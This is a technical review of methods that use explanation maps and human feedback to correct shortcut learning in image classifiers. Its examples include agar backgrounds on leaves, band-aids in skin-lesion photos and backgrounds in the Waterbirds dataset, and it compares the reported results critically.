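The masks also could not exclude false cues on the leaf itself. The infected plants had spent two days in humid plastic bags, while the team describes the healthy plants as untreated. If the bags left some trace in the leaf tissue, a network could use it to score well on every test in the table. Ruling this out would require testing the network on plants from another experiment or, preferably, from a field.

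Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a classifier for everyday photographs, where the pictures of horses carried a source tag in the bottom left corner. They penalised input gradients on the tag, and the maps stopped highlighting it. Test accuracy over five classes fell from 78% to 73%. The drop could come from losing a cue that still works on the test images or from damage to useful features. They report no test with the tag removed or moved to pictures of other animals, so their evidence that the classifier stopped using the tag is the change in the maps.

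### How CAIPI turns a correction into new images

The team considered counterexamples equally suitable for correcting the leaf network, but they used only the penalty. The counterexample method, CAIPI, comes from Teso and Kersting's *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). CAIPI draws its maps with LIME. These maps vary from run to run, so Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the patches selected most often.

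CAIPI follows the usual feedback loop, but the person's task depends on the prediction. If the label is wrong, she corrects it and can ignore the map. If the label is right but the map is wrong, she marks the highlighted patches that should not have influenced the prediction. The program then adds the image to the training set, along with *c* altered copies for each marked patch, and retrains the classifier.

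Suppose a classifier correctly labels a leaf "infected", and LIME highlights two disease spots and two patches of agar. The expert marks the two agar patches. With *c* = 3 copies per marked patch, the program makes six copies, so the training set grows by seven images including the original. But each copy changes only one agar patch, so the classifier can still use the other to predict the label. For a background that surrounds the whole leaf, treating all the agar as a single patch would be better, and would give three copies.

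Adding copies of the images with random agar colours makes the agar a less reliable cue. If 50 infected leaves are on light agar and 50 healthy leaves are on dark agar, a rule based only on the agar classifies all 100 correctly. The expert then corrects every image, and the program makes three copies of each, with the agar light or dark at random. The agar rule is right about the 100 originals and about half of the 300 copies, or 62.5% of the 400 images. A rule based on the disease itself can still get all 400 right, so training now favours it. With one copy per image, the agar rule would be right 75% of the time, and with five copies, 58%. If the expert had corrected only one image, the agar rule would still be right about 98.5% of the time, so the method needs many corrections when the cue is this reliable.

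Teso and Kersting give a geometrical argument for linear classifiers. Let the score be $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where $x_1$ describes the leaf and $x_2$ the agar. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from both classes, requires every infected image to score at least 1. Two copies of the same infected leaf have the same $x_1$ but different agar, $x_2$ and $x_2'$. If both score exactly 1, subtracting one score from the other gives

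$$w_2\,(x_2 - x_2') = 0$$

and the agar's weight $w_2$ must be zero. Copies that score above 1 don't force this, so in general the counterexamples only push the weight towards zero.

CAIPI can be attached to any classifier, but how well it works depends on the classifier. Teso and Kersting tested it on Ross and colleagues' tiny two-rule images, with a simulated annotator who favoured one of the rules. Counterexamples had little effect on a standard max-margin classifier, which can spread its weight over many features and so follow both rules at once. The counterexamples had a clearer effect on a variant that sets most weights to zero, moving it towards the intended rule.

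Teso and Kersting warned in their 2018 version that the maps of a barely trained classifier can be arbitrarily bad and may draw an annotator's attention to the wrong things. They suggest showing maps only after some rounds of ordinary labelling. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) later applied CAIPI to photographs of people, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) used generative models to make counterexamples.

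### Two questionnaires about trust

Both groups also asked whether explanations affect people's trust in a classifier. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The task was to classify 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white images, which counted as positive if both top corners were white. Each student saw three sessions of five rounds. The predictions were the same in every session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, and only the explanations differed. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes.

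| Explanations shown | It learned to classify correctly | It learned the correct rule | I would like to check ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Settle on the correct corners | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Never settle on the correct corners | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Wrong explanations reduced the students' confidence in both the rule and the predictions, although the predictions had not changed. The sample is very small, and seeing all three sessions probably made the study's purpose obvious to the students.

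Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for 106 people recruited through Facebook and a computer science student forum. They randomly assigned 33 people to see no explanations, 36 to see explanations that eventually showed the correct rule, and 37 to see explanations that eventually showed a wrong one. Everyone saw 30 images, and the accuracy of the predictions rose in three stages from 50% to 100%.

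The study gives clearer evidence that wrong explanations lower trust than that correct ones raise it. On a standard trust questionnaire, people who saw wrong explanations gave lower scores than those who saw no explanations (p = 0.0016) or correct ones (p = 0.0003). The paper reports no significant difference between correct explanations and none. Belief that the AI had learned the correct rule rose significantly over the three stages in both of those groups, but not among people who saw wrong explanations, even though the predictions they saw became perfect.

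Neither questionnaire tested whether feedback removes a bias, because the participants could not correct anything and the researchers had scripted both the predictions and the explanations. The researchers also did not ask the plant physiologists whether they trusted the corrected leaf network. The results do show why a hidden bias is dangerous. People lose trust when an explanation looks wrong, so a correction that makes the explanation look right while the network still uses the misleading cue could remove the sign that would have warned them.

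## Skin lesions: coloured patches and dark corners

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, which researchers use to train classifiers to recognise skin cancer. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch, which some papers call a band-aid, but none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A classifier that relies on the patches could therefore miss a melanoma photographed with a patch beside it.

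The coloured patches are separate from the lesion, just as the agar is separate from the sugar beet leaves, so a mask can cover them. But researchers did not add the patches to create a bias, and the collection has no malignant lesion with a patch. It therefore offers no ready-made test of how a classifier performs when a patch no longer indicates a benign lesion.

### Penalising what a patch contributes

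RRR measures how the prediction responds to tiny changes in the marked pixels. CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), the method that Rieger and colleagues introduced in *Interpretations are useful*, instead estimates how much the marked pixels contribute, as a group, to the class scores. It splits the network's raw scores $g(x)$ into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

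Here $\beta$ is the contribution of the marked region and $\gamma$ is everything else. The program carries this split through the network one layer at a time. In a layer that only multiplies and adds, it can trace each product back to the patch or to the rest of the image. ReLU, the common step that sets negative values to zero, is harder to split. If the patch contributes 3 and the lesion −2, their sum is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU to each separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The method needs a convention for dividing up the 1, so $\beta$ is an estimate.

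The explanation error is the distance between $\beta$ and a target set by the user. For a patch, the target is zero. RRR has to differentiate a derivative during training, which takes a lot of memory. CDEP computes $\beta$ during the forward pass and needs little more memory than ordinary training. It also lets developers freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

CDEP can also target some cues that no mask can isolate. Rieger and colleagues tested it on digits whose colours correlated with their labels, penalising the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy on digits with inverted colours from 0.2% to 31.0%, though the network still got most of them wrong. With RRR, accuracy stayed at 0.2%.

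The skin lesion experiments used 21,654 images, 19,372 of them benign. A program marked the coloured patches automatically by splitting each image into segments and selecting those whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule suits the collection, which according to Friedrich and colleagues shows only Europeans with lighter skin, but it might mark healthy skin as a patch on other patients.

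Rieger and colleagues then retrained the last layers of VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the classifier finds with the share of its cancer warnings that are correct.

| Training | AUC, no patches in test | F1, no patches in test | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
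|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best in every column, but by small margins. Training without the patched images, which made up nearly half of the training data, scored within 0.02 of CDEP in every column. RRR probably did poorly because of how Rieger and colleagues ran it. They were short of memory, so they had to use batches of 16 images and a very low learning rate, and could not search widely for better settings. Friedrich and colleagues later trained the same type of network with RRR and found almost no loss of accuracy on images without patches.

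### Two tests that miss the dangerous case

Neither of these test sets can show whether a classifier has stopped using the patches. Without patched images, a test can't detect the bias, and on a random split that includes them, the bias can raise the score. Suppose two classifiers get 88% of lesions right when they judge by appearance, but one of them labels every lesion with a patch benign. On a random split, that classifier gets every patched image right, because they are all benign, while the other gets only 88% of them right. Correcting the bias could therefore lower a classifier's score.

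Friedrich and colleagues included the ISIC images in their benchmark of six methods, again using VGG16. Their main test set left out the patched images. A second set had the same malignant lesions, but all its benign lesions had patches. The table gives accuracy on both sets and the wrong-reason score (WR) measured with three explainers, all in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches on benign | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
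|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4 | 93.0 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 | 94.2 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 | 92.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 80.3 | 94.5 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 92.3 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 | 92.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 87.5 | 92.6 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

No method improved accuracy on the images without patches. The most striking change was for RRR-G, the penalty on Grad-CAM maps. Its WR on those maps fell from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback improved the explanations, though not accuracy. But RRR-G trains the network to lower those same values. LIME, which RRR-G does not use in training, still marked about a third of the patch area as important.

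They also interpret the higher accuracy on patched images as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. This may be true, but patched images seem to be easier for other reasons too. Rieger and colleagues trained one network without any patched images, so it could not have learned the cue, yet its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.93 when the test set included patched images.

Comparing methods is more informative. Without correction, the gap in accuracy between the two test sets was 4.6 points. With RBR, it was 14.2 points, even though RBR halved WR on input gradients. RBR's accuracy varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence that it made the bias worse. The result does show that WR can fall without the model depending less on patches. With RRR-G, the gap was 3.9 points, hardly smaller than without correction.

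Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) came closer to the missing test in *Reveal to Revise* by cutting real band-aids out of ISIC images and pasting them onto test images. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.5% for VGG16, from 83.3% to 76.8% for ResNet-18, and from 85.4% to 80.1% for EfficientNet-B0, a more recent convolutional network. Some of this loss may come from band-aids covering part of the lesion.

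They then retrained the last layers with RRR. VGG16 scored 74.4% with the pasted band-aids and 78.0% without them, so the gap shrank from 8.6 to 3.6 points. The gap hardly changed for the other two networks. Pahde and colleagues also measured what share of the explanation fell on the band-aid, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an explainer that passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. This share fell from 45.5% to 14.3% for VGG16. The correction reduced the bias in this network, but the maps changed much more than the accuracy did.

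### Dark corners and replacement cues

After correcting the first cue, Friedrich and colleagues noticed a second. In their example, a lesion with a red patch, the Grad-CAM map of the RRR-corrected network highlights the dark corners of the photograph. Microscopes can leave a black border around the lesion, so these corners may come from the equipment. Friedrich and colleagues consider this a benefit of the feedback loop, because correcting one cue revealed another they had not known about.

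Their evidence is a few example maps, and they did not measure how much the network relied on the corners before or after the correction, so it may have used them all along. Programs usually scale each map to its highest value, so a very strong response to the patch can make everything else look faint. Once the patch's value falls, the corners stand out even if their influence has not changed.

The correction may also have increased the influence of dark corners. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence for "benign", with a weight $w_1$ for a patch and $w_2$ for dark corners. The two cues always occur together in the training images, and fitting the labels requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Training that keeps weights small minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ under this constraint, which gives each cue a weight of 1. If a penalty then forces $w_1$ to zero, $w_2$ has to rise to 2. The classifier no longer responds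 to patches, but a photograph with dark corners and no patch now gets twice as much false evidence that the lesion is benign.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that reducing a network's reliance on one cue can amplify its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that there is still no theory of when this happens, and that any set of corrections covers only some of the cues in real data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that researchers mostly check whether a model avoids the known cue, which would not reveal that it had switched to another.

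But correcting one cue does not always make a network rely more on another. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 for skin markers (lines that doctors draw on the skin), then band-aids, then rulers. They kept each earlier RRR penalty in place so that the network would not relearn an old cue. Correcting the skin markers also reduced the share of the explanation that fell on band-aids, from 45.5% to 35.0%, and on rulers, from 24.2% to 21.3%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network's internal features for these cues overlap. After all three corrections, accuracy on images with a pasted-in cue had risen from 71.8% to 72.4% for skin markers, from 71.5% to 74.5% for band-aids and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original images stayed at about 80%.

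This experiment tracked only the three cues the researchers already knew about. If the network had come to rely more on dark corners, these measurements would not have shown it.

### Describing a cue by examples

Masks take a lot of work to draw, and they are little use for a cue that is not confined to one part of the image, such as a colour tint or a brighter exposure. A person can instead specify the cue by collecting images that contain it. For each image, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the network has learned to detect band-aids, adding one to any image should move that image's point in roughly the same direction. An estimate of this direction is called a concept activation vector.

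*Reveal to Revise* offers two ways to find the examples. The first groups similar explanation maps, much as the leaf team did, and a person checks whether an unusual group shares an artefact. The second shows the image regions that matter most to a single internal feature. Only the second revealed that a network estimating children's ages from hand X-rays used the metal "L" that radiologists had placed beside each hand. The dataset shows all hands at a similar size, so the "L" looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and the network could estimate age from the letter's size.

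A simple way to calculate the direction is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the cue from images without it, and use its weights. These weights may not point in the direction in which the cue changes an image's internal features. Suppose one feature is the sum of a band-aid signal and random noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second feature from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding a band-aid changes only the first feature, so the true direction is (1, 0).

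Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, avoid this error with a simpler formula:

$$h = \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t(x) - \bar t\,\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $t(x)$ is 1 if the image contains the cue and 0 if it does not, and the bars mark averages. The formula weights each feature by how it varies with the cue, so the noise-only feature gets no weight. A test added known cues to images and measured the actual change in VGG16's activations. The formula's directions had an alignment above 90% with the average change, while those from linear classifiers stayed below 60%.

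*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension that partly automates the collection of examples. A person starts with a few examples, and the program calculates a direction $h$ from them. The program then ranks all the images by the score $h^\top a(x)$, and the person checks the highest ones, corrects their labels and repeats the process. For rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays, the top-scoring images that nobody had labelled as containing the cue turned out to contain it. The program can also trace the score back to the pixels to make a mask, so penalties such as RRR can be used without hand-drawn masks.

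The masks do not always cover the whole cue. When Pahde and colleagues tested the method by planting a black microscope-like circle in melanoma images, the maps mostly marked the circle's edge and left out much of the dark area. They also found that searching for unusual groups can miss a dominant cue. A timestamp planted in images of the digestive tract did not clearly stand out as an outlier, although a different method of grouping the network's decisions could help expose it.

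### Making the network insensitive to a direction

Anders and colleagues developed ClArC (class artifact compensation), which has two versions. The projective version needs no retraining. Whenever the network classifies an image, it replaces the activation along the cue's direction with the average for images without the cue:

$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - \bar z)$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar z$ is the average activation of the images without the cue. If an image has activations (3, 5), the direction is (1, 0) and the cue-free average along it is 1, then the corrected activations are (1, 5). The augmentive version adds the direction to the activations during further training while keeping the labels the same, so that the network learns to ignore the direction.

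Dreyer and colleagues added RR-ClArC, which carries the idea of RRR over to a direction. Its explanation error is

$$L = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

where $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. RRR penalises the response to each marked pixel, while this loss penalises the response to a small step along the cue's direction. The layers that produce the activations have to stay frozen, or the direction would shift during training. Like RRR, the penalty controls the gradient only at the training images.

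The penalty can apply to a single class, which helps when the same feature is a false cue for one class and a real one for another. Dreyer and colleagues planted timestamps in photographs of tench, a fish. Both versions of ClArC reduced accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where similar features are useful. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on those classes when it penalised the timestamp only for tench.

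In Pahde and colleagues' 2023 tests on real band-aids, the two versions of ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on images with pasted band-aids only from 71.5% to about 73%, and barely changed accuracy in the other two networks. The share of the explanation on the band-aid fell only slightly.

A stronger, planted cue gave a more surprising result. Pahde and colleagues added a short text to some training images of one class, and then to every test image. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on these test images was 30.2% without correction and 79.4% after the augmentive version of ClArC. Yet the share of the explanation that fell on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. RRR cut that share to 24.6% but reached only 65.9% accuracy, so choosing between the two corrections by their maps would have favoured the less effective one. This is the reverse of a hidden bias, because the map still shows a cue that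 now causes far fewer errors. The augmentive version of ClArC barely helped VGG16, and even RRR reached only 32.4% on that model. Pahde and colleagues think that retraining only the last layer was not enough for such a strong cue.

Dreyer and colleagues tested all these methods on ISIC images with a cue that people can hardly see. They hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which changes each value very slightly. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images without the message, then with the message in every image.

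| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
| RRR | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 83.1 / 68.7 |
| ClArC, projective | 75.1 / 49.0 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| ClArC, augmentive | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC gave all three networks their highest accuracy on images with the hidden message. The message covers the whole image, so RRR's mask had to cover the lesion too, which put RRR at a disadvantage. Dreyer and colleagues say that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt performance on clean images, but here it lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on them by 5.5 percentage points. The projective version of ClArC lowered it far more, from 84.2% to 19.7%.

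### When the direction carries useful information

Projection is harmless only if images without the cue do not vary along its direction. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) checked this for bright reflections in ISIC images. Images without reflections varied considerably along the "reflection" direction, and those with pale skin or white patches of skin scored especially high. These features may matter for the diagnosis, and projection removes them along with the reflection.

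When Bareeva and colleagues suppressed the directions for band-aids, skin markers and reflections together in ResNet-18, its accuracy on clean images fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. In a test with synthetic pictures of birds, suppressing the directions for ten background objects cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%.

Their remedy is to apply the projection only when it seems necessary. One condition is that the network has predicted a class associated with the cue. Another is that a separate detector finds the cue in the image. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean ISIC images, then on images with an added reflection.

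| Projection applied | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.5 / 20.1 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 63.8 / 56.8 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| When the class goes with the cue | 78.2 / 47.7 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| When the class goes with the cue and the detector finds it | 79.2 / 27.4 | 83.0 / 50.3 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Requiring both conditions almost restores the accuracy on clean images, but for ResNet-18 it leaves accuracy on images with reflections at about 50%, where it was before any correction. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate conditions can leave the correction switched off when it should apply. Using the predicted class alone worked better for ResNet-18, raising accuracy on images with reflections by 9.4 points with no loss on clean images. For VGG16, always applying the projection gave the best accuracy on images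 with reflections but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 16 points. Bareeva and colleagues also propose, but did not test, letting a medical expert inspect the explanation and decide in each case whether to apply the correction.

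## Birds and their backgrounds: region marks against group labels

Researchers had to edit skin lesion photographs to test their corrections properly, but Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, already includes images in which the background is a misleading cue, such as waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Some corrections use a person's marks showing where the bird is, and others use only a label for whether the background is land or water.

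### Four groups of pictures

Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) lists the number of pictures in each group.

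| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Developers use the validation pictures to choose settings such as the learning rate. Here those pictures are split evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since developers normally set aside part of the skewed training data for validation. The even split helps any method tuned on it, because settings that make a network rely on the background score badly.

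Sagawa and colleagues first applied ordinary training to a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) pretrained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, was 97.3%, while a classifier that used only the background would get 95.0%. The network's worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, even though it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised the exceptions. When they stopped training after a single pass over the data, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%.

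Later studies with the same type of network got 73% to 75% on the worst group with ordinary training. A correction can therefore be judged fairly only against a baseline from a similar set-up.

Petryk and colleagues also used a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which every training picture shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. A classifier can therefore fit the training labels equally well by using the bird or the background. Ordinary training gives a worst-group accuracy of 34% to 40% on this version.

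### Boxes around a few birds

Drawing a box around a bird takes much less work than tracing its outline. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested whether boxes are good enough. They recommend an explanation error called the Energy loss:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = -\,\frac{\sum_d M_d\,A_d^+}{\sum_d A_d^+}$$

$M_d$ is 1 for pixels inside the box and 0 outside, and $A_d^+$ is the explanation map with negative values set to zero. The fraction is the share of the map's importance that falls inside the box. If the map contains 10 units of importance and 6 are in the box, the loss is −0.6; if all 10 are, it is −1. The loss does not depend on where in the box the importance falls, so the network can ignore background in the box's corners. Rao and colleagues compared this with an L1 loss, which measures the difference between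 map and box pixel by pixel and so pushes the network to highlight the whole box.

Rao and colleagues first worked with PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. With boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of the training data, the share of importance inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes on all of them. This fits the earlier finding that RRR needed only a few dozen masks on digits. When they enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, the Energy loss worked almost as well, but the L1 loss did markedly worse.

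These tests show that feedback can change the maps even when it is imprecise and takes little effort to give. They can't show that the feedback removes a bias, because the test photographs have the same typical backgrounds as the training photographs. Rao and colleagues did not repeat the enlarged-box test on Waterbirds.

On Waterbirds-100, they used boxes for a random 1% of the training pictures (about 48). They also removed the mismatched pictures from the validation set, so nothing in it indicated that the bird was what mattered. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the two groups missing from training and on the whole test set. B-cos networks are designed so that their maps give each pixel's exact contribution to the score.

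| Network and training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no boxes | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, Energy loss on input maps | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, no boxes | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-50, Energy loss on input maps | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, Energy loss on last-layer maps | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

Rao and colleagues highlight the B-cos network and report that its worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. But they treat waterbirds on land as the worst group. This network did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. By the usual definition, which takes the group with the lowest accuracy, the gain was about 3 points instead of 13.

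The results for the ordinary ResNet-50 support boxes more strongly. When the Energy loss was applied to maps from its last convolutional layer, accuracy on its weaker group rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, although results for landbirds on water varied a lot between runs. When the loss was applied to input maps, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell. The B-cos network gained less than the ordinary one, so exact maps evidently don't guarantee a better correction.

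Rao and colleagues also reversed the task. They marked the area outside the box as relevant and tested whether the network could tell land from water. Without boxes, the B-cos network classified 43.4% of the waterbirds on land as "water" and the other 56.6% as "land". Marking the bird as relevant raised the "water" share to 56.1%, while marking the background raised the "land" share to 62.8%. The training pictures and labels were identical in both cases, so the information about which task was intended must have come from the marks.

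### A phrase instead of a box

Petryk and colleagues used phrases instead of boxes. Their method, GALS (guiding visual attention with language specification), uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to score how well a picture matches a text. They gave CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and for each phrase used Grad-CAM to map which parts of each training picture raised the match score. They then averaged the two maps, which have only 7 by 7 cells.

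The explanation error resembles that of RRR, but it uses absolute values instead of squares and a graded mask:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_d \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_d}\,(1 - A_d)\right|$$

$A_d$ is CLIP's map, scaled between 0 and 1, and $y$ is the classifier's output. A pixel where $A_d$ is 0.9 gets a tenth of the penalty of a pixel where $A_d$ is 0.

Over ten runs with ResNet-50, GALS raised worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 73.1% to 76.5%, a modest gain given that each figure has a standard deviation of more than 2 points. On Waterbirds-100, GALS raised it from 34.3% to 56.7%. Petryk and colleagues also drew maps with RISE, an explainer not used in training. On Waterbirds-100, the highest point of the map fell on the bird in 59.3% of pictures, up from 46.5%.

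CLIP did much worse when it classified the birds itself. Its worst-group accuracy was 43.5% without any training on the dataset. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's features reached 56.9% on the original Waterbirds and 32.2% on Waterbirds-100. GALS uses CLIP only to locate a bird, and the network trained on the labels learns the finer distinction.

The phrase describes the object, so nobody has to know what the false cue is. Petryk and colleagues also used "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat" to train a classifier for five red-meat dishes, without singling out a particular cue, and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. But GALS works poorly when CLIP can't find the object, and they say it only suits cues that occupy different pixels from the relevant features.

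The researchers tuned their settings on the evenly spread validation set, which may have affected the results. They too reversed the task on Waterbirds-100. With the same training pictures and settings, ordinary training averaged 69.8% over the four groups for birds and 86.8% for backgrounds. A single network that scores 69.8% on birds can score at most about 80% on backgrounds, because every mismatched picture it gets right in one task counts as an error in the other. The two figures must therefore come from networks that behaved differently, probably because the validation labels influenced which networks the researchers kept.

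The results with boxes are more convincing in one respect, because Rao and colleagues used no mismatched validation pictures. They reached almost the same worst-group accuracy, 56.1%, with an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same Waterbirds-100 pictures.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, corrected the same bias without explanation maps. They first tested an ordinarily trained network on the same birds against a plain grey background to see what it had learned. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

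| Training pictures | Land and water backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds evenly mixed | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matching | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without mismatched pictures got only 38.4% right on its worst group, but 94.0% once the background was removed. It had therefore learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds.

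Both results are possible because the network recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight when it adds up the evidence from the two. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that a waterbird contributes +1 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest contributes −2. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If the forest is replaced with grey, the background contributes nothing, the total is +1, and the prediction is correct.

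Much of that weighting happens in the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on validation pictures in which all four groups were equally common, with 133 pictures per group (532 in total). In these balanced pictures the background matches the bird only half the time, so it no longer helps to predict the label. A penalty on the weights encouraged the new layer to drop features that didn't help. They repeated the training with ten random selections of pictures and averaged the weights.

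The next table compares this with other methods on the original Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. All of them used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and had access to the evenly spread validation set. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues studied, trains the network to reduce its error on whichever group has the highest error. The GALS figures come from Petryk and colleagues, and the others from Kirichenko and colleagues.

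| Method | What people supply | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALS | A phrase naming the object | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| Training on an equal number from each group | Group labels for the training and validation pictures | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training and validation pictures | 74.9 | 91.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for the 1,199 validation pictures | 74.9 | 92.9 |

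Group labels achieved far more here than regions derived from a phrase. They worked well even when most of the data was discarded. The smallest group has 56 training pictures, so taking an equal number from each group leaves only 224, but training on such a subset gave 89.1%. Last-layer retraining did lower average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2%, as one would expect when a network stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time.

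Part of the difference comes from the data rather than the kind of annotation. Last-layer retraining used the validation set, which contains 599 mismatched pictures, as training data, while GALS used it only for tuning. A fairer test would train both methods on the same pictures. Boxes can't be included in this comparison because Rao and colleagues report results only for Waterbirds-100.

Group labels also help only if the network is trained carefully. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 76.9% with standard settings. Once a network has memorised every training picture, no group has any training error left to reduce. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on the network's weights, and to 86.0% with training stopped after one pass.

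### How far the last-layer result extends

Much of the network's ability to recognise birds may come from ImageNet, which contains many bird species. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the object to classify, which was harder to recognise. When the digit always corresponded to the label, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group.

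Retraining the last layer on balanced images recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. For clothing, features from a network trained only on the top digits worked about as well, so the recovery doesn't prove that the original network had learned anything about clothing. A network may fail to learn the relevant feature if the false cue is perfectly reliable and much simpler, and retraining the last layer can't make up for that.

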